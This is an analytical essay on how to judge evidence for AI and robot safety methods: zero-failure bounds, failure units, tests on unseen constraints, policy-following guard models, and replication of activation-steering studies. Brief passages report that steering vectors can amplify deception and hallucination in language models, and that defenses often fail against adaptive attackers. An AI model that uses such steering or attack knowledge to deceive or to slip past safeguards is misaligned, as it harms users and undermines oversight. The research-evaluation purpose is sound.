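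Tuning on the test cases can make a method look safer than it is. Suppose a team tries ten settings of a method, and every one fails in 5% of trials. Each setting has a 7.7% chance of 50 clean trials, but there is a 55% chance that at least one of the ten will have them. If the team reports only that setting, readers will see a perfect record and compute an upper limit on the failure rate that doesn't apply. The team can avoid this by choosing the setting first and then running it on fresh trials.

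HardFlow's safety rate depends heavily on the weight λ, which keeps a sample close to what the base model would have produced. Li and colleagues varied λ on the same arm task that supplies the headline result. The safety rate stayed at 1.00 between half and ten times the default λ, but fell to 0.64 at a tenth of the default and 0.10 at zero. The stable result over a twentyfold range suggests that the default wasn't just a lucky choice. Still, an adopter can't assume that whatever value suits a new robot will also be safe.

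Pooling only the clean variants of the arm experiment would overstate the evidence for the default setting. Seven variants had perfect records, including one with an extra obstacle that split the permitted region in two. If each had 50 trials, the total would be 350, with an upper limit of 0.85% on the failure rate. But that total leaves out the variants that failed, and an adopter will run a single setting. The clean variants make it more plausible that the default is safe, but they don't add 300 trials to its record.

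### Plans, trips and hours

A failure rate depends on whether failures are counted per trial, per time step or per grid point. In the fluid task, gradient guidance broke the limits in 36% of trials, at 13% of time steps and at 4% of grid points, so the same runs could be reported as 64%, 87% or 96% safe. Li and colleagues report all three failure rates. The share of trials is the relevant one if a single violation can damage the equipment, while the share of grid points would matter more if harm built up gradually.

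The arm's trials can similarly be counted by trip or by plan. The arm carries out eight steps of each plan, and an average trip takes 52.5 steps, so 50 trips contain about 350 plans. A developer could claim 350 successes and an upper limit of 0.85% per plan, but a trip takes about seven plans, so the limit per trip is still about 5.8%. Plans within a trip are also not independent, since each starts where the last one left the arm, and this weakens the per-plan claim.

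For a factory, the natural unit may be an hour of operation. If the arm makes one trip a minute and fails in 5.8% of trips, the chance of at least one collision in an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁶⁰ ≈ 97%.

So 50 clean trips, less than an hour's work at that pace, are compatible with a collision in almost every hour. To show with 95% confidence that an hour passes safely 99% of the time, the arm would need 299 clean hours, or nearly 18,000 trips. For a chatbot, the corresponding units are an answer, a conversation and a day's traffic. A filter that misses a harmful answer once in every 10,000 answers will miss 100 a day on a service that produces a million answers daily.

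A good report states the safety rate in the unit that matches the harm, and gives enough detail about the length of each trial to convert the rate to another unit. It should also count a trial as failed if any part of it failed.

### Better than the rivals, or safe enough

Fifty trials are enough to show that one method beats another when the difference is large. On the robot arm, HardFlow had no collisions and the best rival in the main comparison had 12. If the two were equally safe, and the 12 collisions had fallen at random among the 100 trials, the chance that all of them would land on the rival is

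C(50, 12) / C(100, 12) ≈ 0.0001,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That is about one in 8,700. Chance is a poor explanation for such a gap, though this calculation can't show whether the rival was well tuned.

The maze result is less clear-cut. Gradient guidance failed six times, for which the same calculation gives 1.3%. If it had failed only twice, for a safety rate of 0.96, the figure would have been 25%, and 50 trials would have been too few to show a difference. HardFlow and SafeFlowMatcher were both safe in all 50 trials, but they could still differ in safety. If one had a true failure rate of 1% and the other never failed, they would still tie about 60% of the time.

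For photo editing, the advantage is beyond reasonable doubt, even allowing for repeated portraits. The closest rival exceeded the limit in 61 edits. With five edits per portrait, those failures involve portraits of at least 13 different people. If each method were equally likely to be the one that failed on a given portrait, the chance that it would be the rival all 13 times would be one in 8,192. Giving both methods the same portraits or the same noise vectors makes a comparison more sensitive because both are tested on the same hard cases. Miller recommends this kind of pairing for language models too.

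Judging whether HardFlow is safe enough requires an acceptable failure rate, which depends on the use and can't be set from its rivals' scores. A method that collides in 5% of trips would be a great improvement on one that collides in 24%, but it would still be too dangerous to use near factory staff. The public accounts don't distinguish between being safer than the rivals and being safe enough. Zewe's headline refers to "safety-critical situations", and Infobae's *Así funciona el algoritmo del MIT* (2026) says that HardFlow opens the door to settings where an error could have critical consequences. The experiments provide strong evidence that HardFlow is safer than the projection methods on the robot arm, but they don't rule out a failure rate that would be intolerable in the settings both articles describe.

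### Failures too rare to test for

When the acceptable failure rate is very low, proving safety through trials without a failure becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would need. American traffic deaths ran at about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need around 12.5 years.

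By then the software would have changed many times, and it's debatable how much of the old mileage would count for the new version. Plug-and-play methods are especially prone to this problem because they are supposed to work with new constraints and base models, and each combination is in some sense a new system with no record of its own.

Each trial provides more information if researchers record how close it came to failure. HardFlow's edits had an average LPIPS of 0.048 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the limit of 0.06 is six standard deviations above the average. Assuming a normal distribution, about one edit in a billion would violate the limit, but that estimate is unreliable because the same assumption fails for relaxed projection with guidance. That method had an average of 0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.011, which puts the limit about three standard deviations above the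 average. A normal distribution would predict violations in roughly 0.1% of edits, but 6.1% violated the limit. Margins are still worth publishing, since a shrinking margin can be an early sign of failures. They can't replace a count of failures in the extreme cases, where the shape of the distribution is least certain.

Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Suppose engineers know that a person stands close to the arm's path in 1% of trips, and they run 299 trials under those conditions without a failure. The failure rate in such trips is then below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, so these trips add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Random testing would need about 30,000 trips without a failure to establish the same limit. The method works only if the engineers know which cases are hard and how often they occur. The other 99% of trips need their own evidence,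 since even a small failure rate there could add more to the overall rate than the hard cases do.

### Whether a proof makes trials unnecessary

One might object that this arithmetic doesn't apply to HardFlow, because a theorem covers every possible noise vector rather than a sample of them. If Proposition 1 guarantees that the output meets the constraint, trials only illustrate that result, whether there are 50 or 3,000.

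Engineers run trials to find out whether the assumptions hold, so the objection would be sound only if that were already certain. Li and colleagues' appendix gives an example. They took the base model's finished plan and, as a single last step, searched for the lowest-cost plan that met the constraint, a method they call post-hoc optimization. The argument behind Proposition 1 applies equally to this method, and they report that its plans satisfied the constraints. However, the arm avoided a collision in only 4% of trials, no better than the 6% it achieved with no safety method. According to Li and colleagues, the plans were physically inconsistent and the robot could not carry them out reliably.

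So a guarantee about plans can hold even when nearly every trip ends in a crash. Only running the arm revealed this, and a handful of trials was enough because the assumption failed most of the time. An assumption that rarely fails takes many more trials to test.

Results from HardFlow's own variants also support this. When Li and colleagues imposed the constraint only in the last 20% of sampling steps, the safety rate dropped to 0.84, which they attribute to the correction coming too late for the final sample to satisfy the constraint. But Proposition 1 still applies to that variant, so either the solver failed in some of those trials or the arm did not follow its plans.

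A proof makes testing more efficient because engineers can test the solver and the arm's motion separately. Without moving the arm, they could check 2,995 plans from varied positions in under ten minutes, at 0.19 seconds per plan. If none failed, they could put the solver's failure rate below 0.1% for positions like those. To test the motion, they can measure how far the arm strays from its plan, in millimeters, at every step, which gives far more information than a single pass or fail at the end of a trip. They still need to run some complete trips to catch anything the list of assumptions left out.

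Someone who has checked the proof and tested its parts this way may reasonably believe that HardFlow's failure rate is far below 5.8%. The 50 published trips add little support for that belief. An adopter who wants to rely on it should ask for the solver logs and tracking errors before asking for more trips from the same starting position.

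## Testing a method on constraints it has not met

People choose a plug-and-play safety method partly so that they can give it constraints its developers never saw. Testing that ability requires new constraints as well as new trials. For example, running HardFlow past the same obstacles another thousand times would not show how well it handles different ones. A constraint can be new in several ways.

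### Degrees of novelty

| Degree of novelty | Robot arm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | The required distance from a pillar rises from 50 to 70 centimeters | A rule that permitted mild swearing now permits none |
| New instance of a known type | Someone adds another pillar | A list of forbidden drug names gets another name |
| New type | After tests with obstacles only, the arm must also keep a cup level | After tests with rules on violence only, the operator adds one on personal data |
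| New combination | The arm must pass the pillars and keep the cup level | A news summary must obey the rules on violence and personal data together |
| Conflicting or impossible set | Obstacles block every route to the target | One rule requires the maximum dose of a medicine, and another forbids all dosage information |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to difficulty. Suppose two pillars stand 1.2 meters apart. If the tip of the arm must stay at least 50 centimeters from each, it has a corridor 20 centimeters wide. Raising the threshold to 70 centimeters closes the corridor, which makes the task impossible if there is no other route.

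Success at one degree doesn't establish success at the next. A guard classifier trained on rules about violence may have learned to recognize violence without learning to read rules. It would then do well on another rule about violence and badly on one about personal data. HardFlow has a different limit. In Li and colleagues' arm experiment, the plan covers only the tip of the arm, so h could not refer to the elbow or to whether a cup is level.

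### How many constraints a test needs

A claim about new constraints is a claim about a whole population of them, so a test has to sample constraints and not just trials. Suppose a tester draws m constraints at random and runs n trials on each. The variance of the average safety rate is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true safety rate from one constraint to another, and σ² is the average variance of a single trial's outcome under a given constraint. Take τ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.09, which fit a method that is safe in about 85% of trials overall. A budget of 200 trials then gives very different precision depending on how the tester divides it.

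| Design | τ²/m | σ²/(mn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 constraints × 50 trials | 0.0100 | 0.00045 | 0.10 |
| 40 constraints × 5 trials | 0.0010 | 0.00045 | 0.04 |
| 200 constraints × 1 trial | 0.0002 | 0.00045 | 0.03 |

Trials that share a constraint are not independent. The 200 trials in the first design give about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the 200 in the second about as much as 90. Even with a million trials on each of its four constraints, the first design would have a standard error of 0.10.

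Now suppose that the method succeeds on all four constraints, with enough trials on each to leave no doubt. The zero-failure bound applies again, this time with constraints in place of trials:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

The method could still fail on up to 53% of constraints it has not encountered. If it succeeded on 40 out of 40 such constraints, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 7%.

Five trials establish little about any one constraint, because a method that fails in 45% of trials under it still has a 5% chance of passing all five. The 40 × 5 design is good for estimating the average and finding weak spots, but a buyer concerned with one particular constraint needs hundreds of trials of that constraint.

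Each of HardFlow's four main experiments used a single set of constraints that was new to the base model. The fluid task's 50 trials each had a different pair of starting and final conditions, but the limits on the flow never changed. Four sets are few, and Li and colleagues chose them. They based the obstacle constraints in both robot tasks on earlier papers by other groups, which left them less room to pick easy cases, but they could still see the obstacles while developing the method. Neither the 53% limit nor any other limit strictly applies to constraints chosen this way.

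Proposition 1 is not enough to show that τ is close to zero for HardFlow, because the same reasoning applies to Projection-All, whose safety rates on the arm, maze and fluid tasks (0.46, 0.22 and 1.00) have a standard deviation of 0.40, twice the τ in the example. Some of that spread must come from differences in the machines and base models. To isolate the effect of the constraints, Li and colleagues could keep the arm and vary only the obstacles. With 40 random layouts and five trips through each, HardFlow would need less than five minutes of planning time on their desktop.

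### New cost limits after training

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward, offers the clearest tests of a changed threshold. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of recordings and must keep the expected total cost of a run below a threshold κ. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone, whose reward is the area it covers and whose cost is the battery power it uses. Most methods fix κ before training, so switching to a smaller battery requires retraining.

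*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a model that takes the cost limit as an input. When the researchers varied the limit after training, the actual cost followed it closely and stayed below it. They describe this as interpolation between the costs in the model's recordings. They also trained a simpler model to imitate the recordings with the cost as a label. It adapted to some extent to limits within the recorded range. When the limit exceeded the highest recorded cost, its actual cost rose sharply in one driving task, and its reward fell in other tasks. A new threshold can also be familiar or unfamiliar to a model, so a test should include limits outside the range of the training data.

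Chemingui and colleagues' method, CAPS, trains several controllers in advance. One pursues reward alone, another keeps cost as low as possible, and any others aim for something in between. At every moment each controller proposes an action a, and CAPS keeps the proposals for which

(cost so far) + Q(s, a) ≤ κ,

where Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the cost still to come. From these it picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The better of two versions was safe in 34 of 38 benchmark tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe tasks would be about 22%.

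CAPS also has a safety guarantee, which in its simplest form assumes that Q is exactly right. κ limits the average cost and is not a hard constraint, so individual runs may exceed it. The type of cost also stays fixed. A drone that learned about battery power can accept a new battery limit, but would need new training for a limit on noise. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the constrained decision transformer by adding a cost penalty during training. It is also designed for new limits on a known cost.

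### New rules in plain language

A language model can take in any rule that fits in its prompt, including a rule of a new type, but it may not obey the rule. CoSA trains a model to follow written safety configs. To test it on new rules, Zhang and colleagues left three risk categories out of the training data: weapons, drugs and sexual content. They then ran eight configs, three of them unseen in training, on 3,200 prompts in total. A language model rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the rating counted as negative if the answer broke the config. The CoSA-Score is the average of these ratings, with a refusal contributing zero.

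| Llama 3.1 8B | Five seen configs | Three unseen configs |
|---|---|---|
| CoSA-Score with CoSA training | 0.408 | 0.293 |
| Helpful but unsafe answers with CoSA training | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| CoSA-Score with the config in the prompt only | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Helpful but unsafe answers with the config in the prompt only | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The trained model's score fell by 0.115 on the unseen configs, but novelty can't explain the whole drop. The model without CoSA training had learned none of the eight configs, and its score also fell, by 0.091. The unseen configs may have been harder, or Llama's original training may have made it refuse more often on those subjects. A test of new constraints needs a control like this one to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

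CoSA training more than tripled the score on the unseen configs. It also raised the share of helpful answers that violated those configs from 2.9% to 8.0%, because the model refused less. The test was also fairly easy. All eight configs came from templates filled with lists of permitted risks, as the training configs did, so the unseen ones covered new subjects in the same form.

Zhang and colleagues' second test set, CoSApien, is closer to what customers might write. Two professional red-teamers, who look for ways to make systems misbehave, drafted ten scenarios, which the team narrowed to five. One involves a public prosecutor who needs to discuss bias in the choice of victims, and another a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that bans alcohol from its stories. Each scenario has 40 prompts, and two other specialists reviewed the set. Human judges rated 77.0% of the CoSA-trained model's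 200 answers as helpful and safe, and 8.0% (16 answers) as helpful but unsafe.

The CoSA-Score on this set was 0.597. A rival system, in which people removed every unsafe answer by hand, scored 0.580. The score therefore ranks a model with 16 violations above a system with none, because enough extra helpfulness outweighs the violations. That trade-off may be reasonable for a preference, but for a hard constraint the share of violations has to be judged separately.

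Guard models that judge content by a written policy show a similar drop. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested image guards on 1,000 cases under 16 familiar policies and another 1,000 under 12 held-out ones. A policy for medical education, for example, may allow a nude picture that a family policy forbids. The paper measured the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper's own larger guard fell from 86.8 on the familiar policies to 67.0 on the held-out ones, and its smaller guard fell from 85.6 to 47.8.

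Difficulty is a weaker explanation here, because human reviewers did slightly better on the held-out policies than on the familiar ones, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash rose from 67.0 to 74.2, overtaking the specialized guard. But most of the open models did worse on the held-out policies, including the ones Song and colleagues used to build their guards.

### Whether the model reads the rule

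A guard can score well on new policies by flagging whatever looks bad in general. Song and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which the same picture is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, and gave credit only when the guard judged both correctly. On the familiar policies, one small general-purpose model had an F1 score of 65.9 but a pair score of 2.0. Its accuracy was 50%, so it had probably flagged almost everything. On the held-out pairs, their larger guard scored 70.4 and Gemini 55.9, although Gemini had the higher F1 score.

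*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran a similar check on text. It took conversations that violated a rule, deleted only that rule from the list, and checked whether the guard now called the conversation safe. DynaGuard-8B did so in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. *DynaGuard* (2025) had reported state-of-the-art results for this guard, including on rules absent from its training. Li, Zhao and Xiao were promoting a rival guard, but the deletion test is easy to repeat, and it is hard to see how a guard that follows its rules could fail it so often.

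Training on more policies helps mainly with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) added rules from one benchmark's training set to a small guard's training data. The guard's score on that benchmark's test set rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but it improved only slightly on two other benchmarks. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a guard fine-tuned at one extreme of a five-level policy scale labeled everything safe and scored 0% at the other four levels.

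When a rule book is long, a method must also find the rules that apply. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, gave a tabletop robot planner a library of 93 written rules. They trained a small model to pick the relevant rules from a description of the task and scene, then tested it on 150 new task and scene combinations. It found 37% of the applicable rules, compared with 24% for a search by similarity of meaning, and picked exactly the right set in 4 of the 150 cases.

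A second model inspects the finished plan and can restore missing rules. In a separate test on 30 new scenes, it supplied about 98% of the missing rules and judged whether plans were safe with 90% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model used. These figures can't simply be combined with the 37%, because they come from different tests. In a third experiment, human reviewers judged the complete system's final plans safe and successful in 3 of the first 10 scenes and 5 of the last 10, after it had learned from the 40 earlier scenes, but a difference of two scenes could easily be luck.

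### Learning rules from reported mistakes

Some rules are hard to write down in advance, such as what colleagues may tell each other about a client. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google researchers, learns such rules from users' corrections and leaves the base guard unchanged. At the end of each day, a larger language model turns the reported mistakes into written policies, and the guard receives the relevant ones with later queries. Where similar cases call for opposite decisions, LiSA adds narrower rules.

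A few wrong reports could produce a bad policy, so LiSA waits for evidence. If s reports support a broad policy and c contradict it, the program uses the policy only when the 5% quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution reaches 0.55. This quantile is a cautious estimate of how often the policy is right. With no contradictions, it equals

0.05^(1/(s + 1)),

which is 0.549 for four reports and 0.607 for five. A broad policy therefore needs at least five supporting reports before it has any effect.

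Kim and colleagues simulated ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks, with 50 queries a day, and five days on a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. No scenario had variants in both the daily queries and the final test. On the test cases, the average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When a fifth of the reports had the wrong label, it still reached 0.917. For a method that reused its policies without waiting for evidence, the same error rate lowered the score from 0.936 to 0.857.

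These results show that a guard can learn the norms of one setting from a modest number of corrections, but not that it will follow a new rule the first time, because it learns from failures that have already reached users. Learning this way is tolerable when a mistake means an unnecessary refusal, but much less so when it means a leaked medical record. The simulation also reported every mistake, whereas real users will miss some. Kim and colleagues warn that live reports may arrive late or share the same errors.

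### Constraints that conflict or cannot be met

HardFlow's main experiments provide no evidence about how it handles impossible requests, which customers will make, usually without realizing it. When no proposed action fits within the cost limit, CAPS takes the one with the lowest estimated cost and continues. Wu and colleagues' robot asks for human help after a plan has failed three inspections. For a hard constraint, only asking for help would be acceptable, provided that the robot is safe while it waits.

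Some CoSApien prompts ask for both permitted and forbidden content, and the right response supplies only the permitted part. The CoSA-trained model still produced some unsafe content on these prompts. Only 21 of the 200 prompts are of this kind, or about four per config, which is too few to measure how often the model produces unsafe content on them.

Rules can also conflict. Song and colleagues' benchmark treats a picture as forbidden if any of seven active policies forbids it. This settles every conflict for a guard that can only allow or block, but not for a chatbot that must state a medicine's maximum dose under one rule and withhold it under another, because withholding it breaks the first rule. The operator has to decide which rule takes priority or when to pass the question to a person, and the tester needs to know that decision before scoring the answer.

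Each impossible case should have a nearly identical partner that is possible. For example, a gripper 10 centimeters wide might have to pass through a gap of 8 centimeters in one trial and 12 in the next. Testers can then count two kinds of error: outputs that break a constraint when the method should have stopped, and unnecessary stops when a solution existed. Without the second count, a method that always stops would get a perfect score. Testers must build the cases so that they know which ones have solutions, because a local solver such as IPOPT can fail on a solvable problem.

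### A protocol for new constraints

The published tests leave gaps that a better design could close at moderate cost:

1. The developers freeze the method before anyone writes the test constraints. This includes settings such as HardFlow's λ and the solver's tolerance. For a system that learns during use, they freeze the learning procedure and report its results before and after learning separately.
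2. Outsiders write the constraints, drawing on a stated population. For a robot, a program can generate obstacle layouts at random. For a chatbot, the testers can collect policies from companies that might use it. CoSApien goes part of the way, since specialists drafted its scenarios, but the selection aimed for variety and was not random.
3. The outsiders cover every degree of novelty, with impossible sets and their solvable partners included, and label each constraint in advance.
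4. Nobody tunes the method for an individual constraint. If someone has to translate a requirement into h, a person outside the development team does it from the published instructions, and mistakes in translation count as failures.
5. The report gives the result for every constraint, with the worst one shown as prominently as the average. It also gives the results of the base model, or of a simple prompted version, on the same constraints.

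With 40 constraints, the testers could assign eight to each degree of novelty. That is enough to expose a method that works only for familiar types, but not to certify a method for any one degree, because eight successes out of eight still allow a failure rate of up to 31%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 constraints without a failure. A computer can generate 59 obstacle layouts in seconds, but specialists would need weeks to write 59 realistic company policies, so testers may prefer to concentrate on the degree that customers will need most.

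The worst results can also be due to chance. Suppose a method is safe in 90% of trials under each of 40 constraints. With five trials per constraint, it would still fail two or more times on about three of them. The testers should rerun the worst few with several hundred fresh trials each and publish both sets of results. If the failures persist, the developers have found a type of constraint that the method can't yet handle, and they can warn users about it.

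## What counts as independent replication

Li and colleagues designed HardFlow, chose its tests, configured the methods they compared it with, and reported the results. This is normal for a new method, and nothing suggests they were careless. But developers make many small choices in this process, and even choices made honestly can all favor their own method. Outsiders can check the work in several ways, which catch different kinds of error.

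### A ladder of checks

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code and data (reproduction) | Misreported numbers, missing settings, results that depend on a lucky random seed | A bug in the code, which will give the same numbers again; an easy choice of tests |
| Reimplementing the method from the paper | Whether the published description is complete; whether the result came from a bug or an unreported trick | Whether the method works outside the original tests |
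| New base models and data | Whether the result depends on one model or dataset | How the method handles other kinds of requirement |
| New constraints | Whether the method can enforce rules that its developers didn't have in mind | How it holds up when someone is trying to break it |
| Attempts by outsiders to make the method fail | Failures too rare or too odd for random tests to find | How often the method fails in ordinary use |

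The checks get harder toward the bottom, though a study can start anywhere. Reproduction is worth doing first because a failure is easy to interpret. Either the published numbers are wrong or the authors left something out of the package. A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret because the replicator may have made the mistake. But reproduction isn't independent replication, since it uses the authors' own implementation, models and data.

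Defenses that passed their developers' tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. If outsiders report finding no failures, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how hard they looked. Their report should state how long they worked, what access they had and whether they were free to publish. Outsiders can also test a robot planner, which may have no attackers, by searching for the starting positions and obstacle layouts that its solver handles worst.

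### Who counts as independent

A replication's independence depends on who chose the tests, who tuned the methods being compared and who gains from the result. Having different authors is not enough, because the developers of a competing method gain when the original method does badly.

Suppose a reader gives a method a 50% chance of working as claimed. The pass rates below are hypothetical, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

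| Who runs the test | Passes if the claim is true | Passes if the claim is false | Chance that it's true after a pass | Chance that it's true after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method's developers | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A neutral group | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| A competitor | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A pass in the developers' own test is only weak evidence that a method works, because developers can adjust the method until it passes. A failure in a competitor's test also calls for some caution, since the competitor had little reason to look for good settings. But a pass in a competitor's test is about as convincing as one from a neutral group.

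Replications also need to be independent of each other, because two studies that share researchers, data and a way of measuring success can contain the same mistake.

### What happened to activation steering

Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a language model's activations as it generates text, looked promising at first. Turner and colleagues and Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and early papers described using it to steer traits such as honesty, positive sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Zou and colleagues also reported that it withstood attacks that defeated safety prompts and fine-tuning. Rimsky and colleagues then proposed Contrastive Activation Addition, a simple and popular method that builds the vector from pairs of contrasting answers.

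In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier work on steering vectors reported average effects on inputs much like those used to build the vector. They tested a method they had not developed, following Rimsky and colleagues' procedure on 40 datasets. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model from the earlier work, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which differs in size, design and training data.

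Each test item was a question with two possible answers, only one of which showed the behavior. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and Tan and colleagues measured

m = logit(answer with the behavior) − logit(other answer).

The first answer is then eᵐ times as likely as the second. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. More steering produces more of the behavior if the slope is positive and less if it is negative.

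For every behavior, the slope varied widely between inputs and was negative for some of them. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behavior. In some datasets the model was easier to steer when the desired answer was labeled A, and in others when it was labeled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when building the vectors.

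Tan and colleagues also built vectors under one prompt and used them under another, for example with a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and a user message that discouraged it. They divided the slope of the imported vector by the slope of a vector built under the new prompt, so a ratio of 1 means the two worked equally well. Vectors that worked under the original prompt usually worked under the new one, but they were weaker on average, especially in Qwen, and for several concepts a reasonable change of prompt made them fail. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, since people mostly want to steer a model toward behavior it doesn't normally show.

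### A good average and a bad third

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would make steering vectors more reliable. They tried seven types of prompt on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. All seven shifted the average in the right direction, and none was clearly the best. But 29% to 43% of the test inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. For individual datasets the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and a vector unrelated to the behavior would produce about 50%.

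These findings don't contradict the early papers. Suppose that the effect of steering on different inputs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of inputs that move the wrong way is then Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If that share is one third, μ is about 0.43σ. With 500 inputs, the standard error of the mean is

σ/√500 ≈ 0.045σ,

so the mean is nearly ten standard errors above zero. A paper that reported only the mean would show an effect far beyond chance, and it would be right. But someone using steering as a safety measure needs it to work on the input in front of them.

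The measure is also strict in that it counts every shift in the wrong direction, however small. Many of the inputs it counts may have kept the same answer at a slightly lower probability.

The agreement between these two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Braun and colleagues took the model, the layer to steer and the measure m from Tan and colleagues, and drew their datasets from the same collection. Two researchers from the first study and three from the second had also worked together on a critical article about steering in 2024. The second study may still be right, but it would have repeated any flaw in the shared measure.

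Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, changed more of the experimental setup. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, tested 50 behaviors, and had the model write open-ended answers instead of choosing between two options. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
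| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for general dispositions but did much worse where the model needed specific knowledge. Its answers were also less relevant to the question (44.0 on average, compared with about 80 for prompting) and less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88). Some of this drop in quality may come from the strongest settings, since Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and quality fell steadily as the strength rose.

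These scores are also limited as evidence of safety because they measure how well steering brings out deception, whereas a developer would want to suppress it. The ease of amplifying bad behavior is itself a concern. Steering raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, by more than 60 points over prompting.

Reimplementation can also expose inconsistencies in a paper's reported figures. The paper reports 50 behaviors with 200 examples each, which would make 10,000 examples, but it gives the total as 2,000. Anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to ask which number is right.

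### Predicting where steering works

If engineers could tell in advance which behaviors they can steer, unreliable steering would be less of a problem. Braun and colleagues found two useful signs in the training data. One is directional agreement, meaning that the difference in activations points in a similar direction for every pair of examples. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction, measured by

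d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the groups with and without the behavior, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with high values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

Bas and Novak, however, found no relation between separation and success. The correlation across their 50 behaviors was −0.045, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.24. But they measured both separation and success differently from Braun and colleagues, so this does not count as a failed replication. They measured separation as the size of the gap between the two groups, without dividing it by the spread. A gap of 2 gives a d′ of 4 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but 0.5 if both are 4. They also defined success as the final score for the behavior, while Braun and colleagues used the change that steering caused.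 A model that already sounded agreeable could get a high final score even if the vector did nothing.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, again reports that directional agreement and separation predict reliable steering. It attributes the failures to behaviors that a single direction in the model's activations can't represent well. The thesis explains the finding more fully but doesn't replicate it, because the author, the model and the 36 datasets are the same as in the earlier paper. The next useful test would be for another group to apply the same two formulas to another model.

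The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Steering works for some behaviors, the average effects are real, and measurements on the training data can partly predict where it will work. A new vector may not work on every input, or under a prompt that its makers didn't try. Even the evidence for this narrower claim comes from open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Because these studies used ordinary prompts, they did not test the 2023 claim about resistance to attacks.

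### Rivals that the authors set up themselves

HardFlow's reputation depends partly on how poorly the competing methods performed, and Li and colleagues set up those methods themselves. Most earlier projection work was on diffusion models, so they condensed eight papers into three representative methods and adapted them to flow matching. All the methods for the arm used ten sampling steps, and the late-projection version always started projecting halfway through sampling.

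Different methods may need different settings, so using the same settings for all of them can be unfair. Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that the safety rate of each varies across reasonable settings with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If researchers try ten settings of their own method and report the best, but try only one setting of the rival's, they will report about 0.85 against 0.70 on average. Unequal tuning alone can therefore produce a respectable lead, though nothing shows that this happened with HardFlow.

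Adapting a method can also remove the reason it worked. One theoretical argument for projecting after every step depends on a sampler that adds a particular amount of noise at each step. Li and colleagues note that the argument doesn't generally extend to the noise-free samplers used in flow matching. Their results are therefore evidence against projection in that setting, but weaker evidence about how the original methods perform in diffusion models.

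Li and colleagues' adapted version of relaxed projection had a safety rate of 0.00 in the maze, even though they took the maze setup from papers that included the two behind the method. Their version ran a fixed number of iterations at each sampling step, which may have been too few. On the arm, where its safety rate was 0.10, it took 0.116 seconds per plan and HardFlow took 0.190, so it could have run more iterations without taking longer than HardFlow. More iterations might not have helped, but the developers of the original methods could have checked this quickly.

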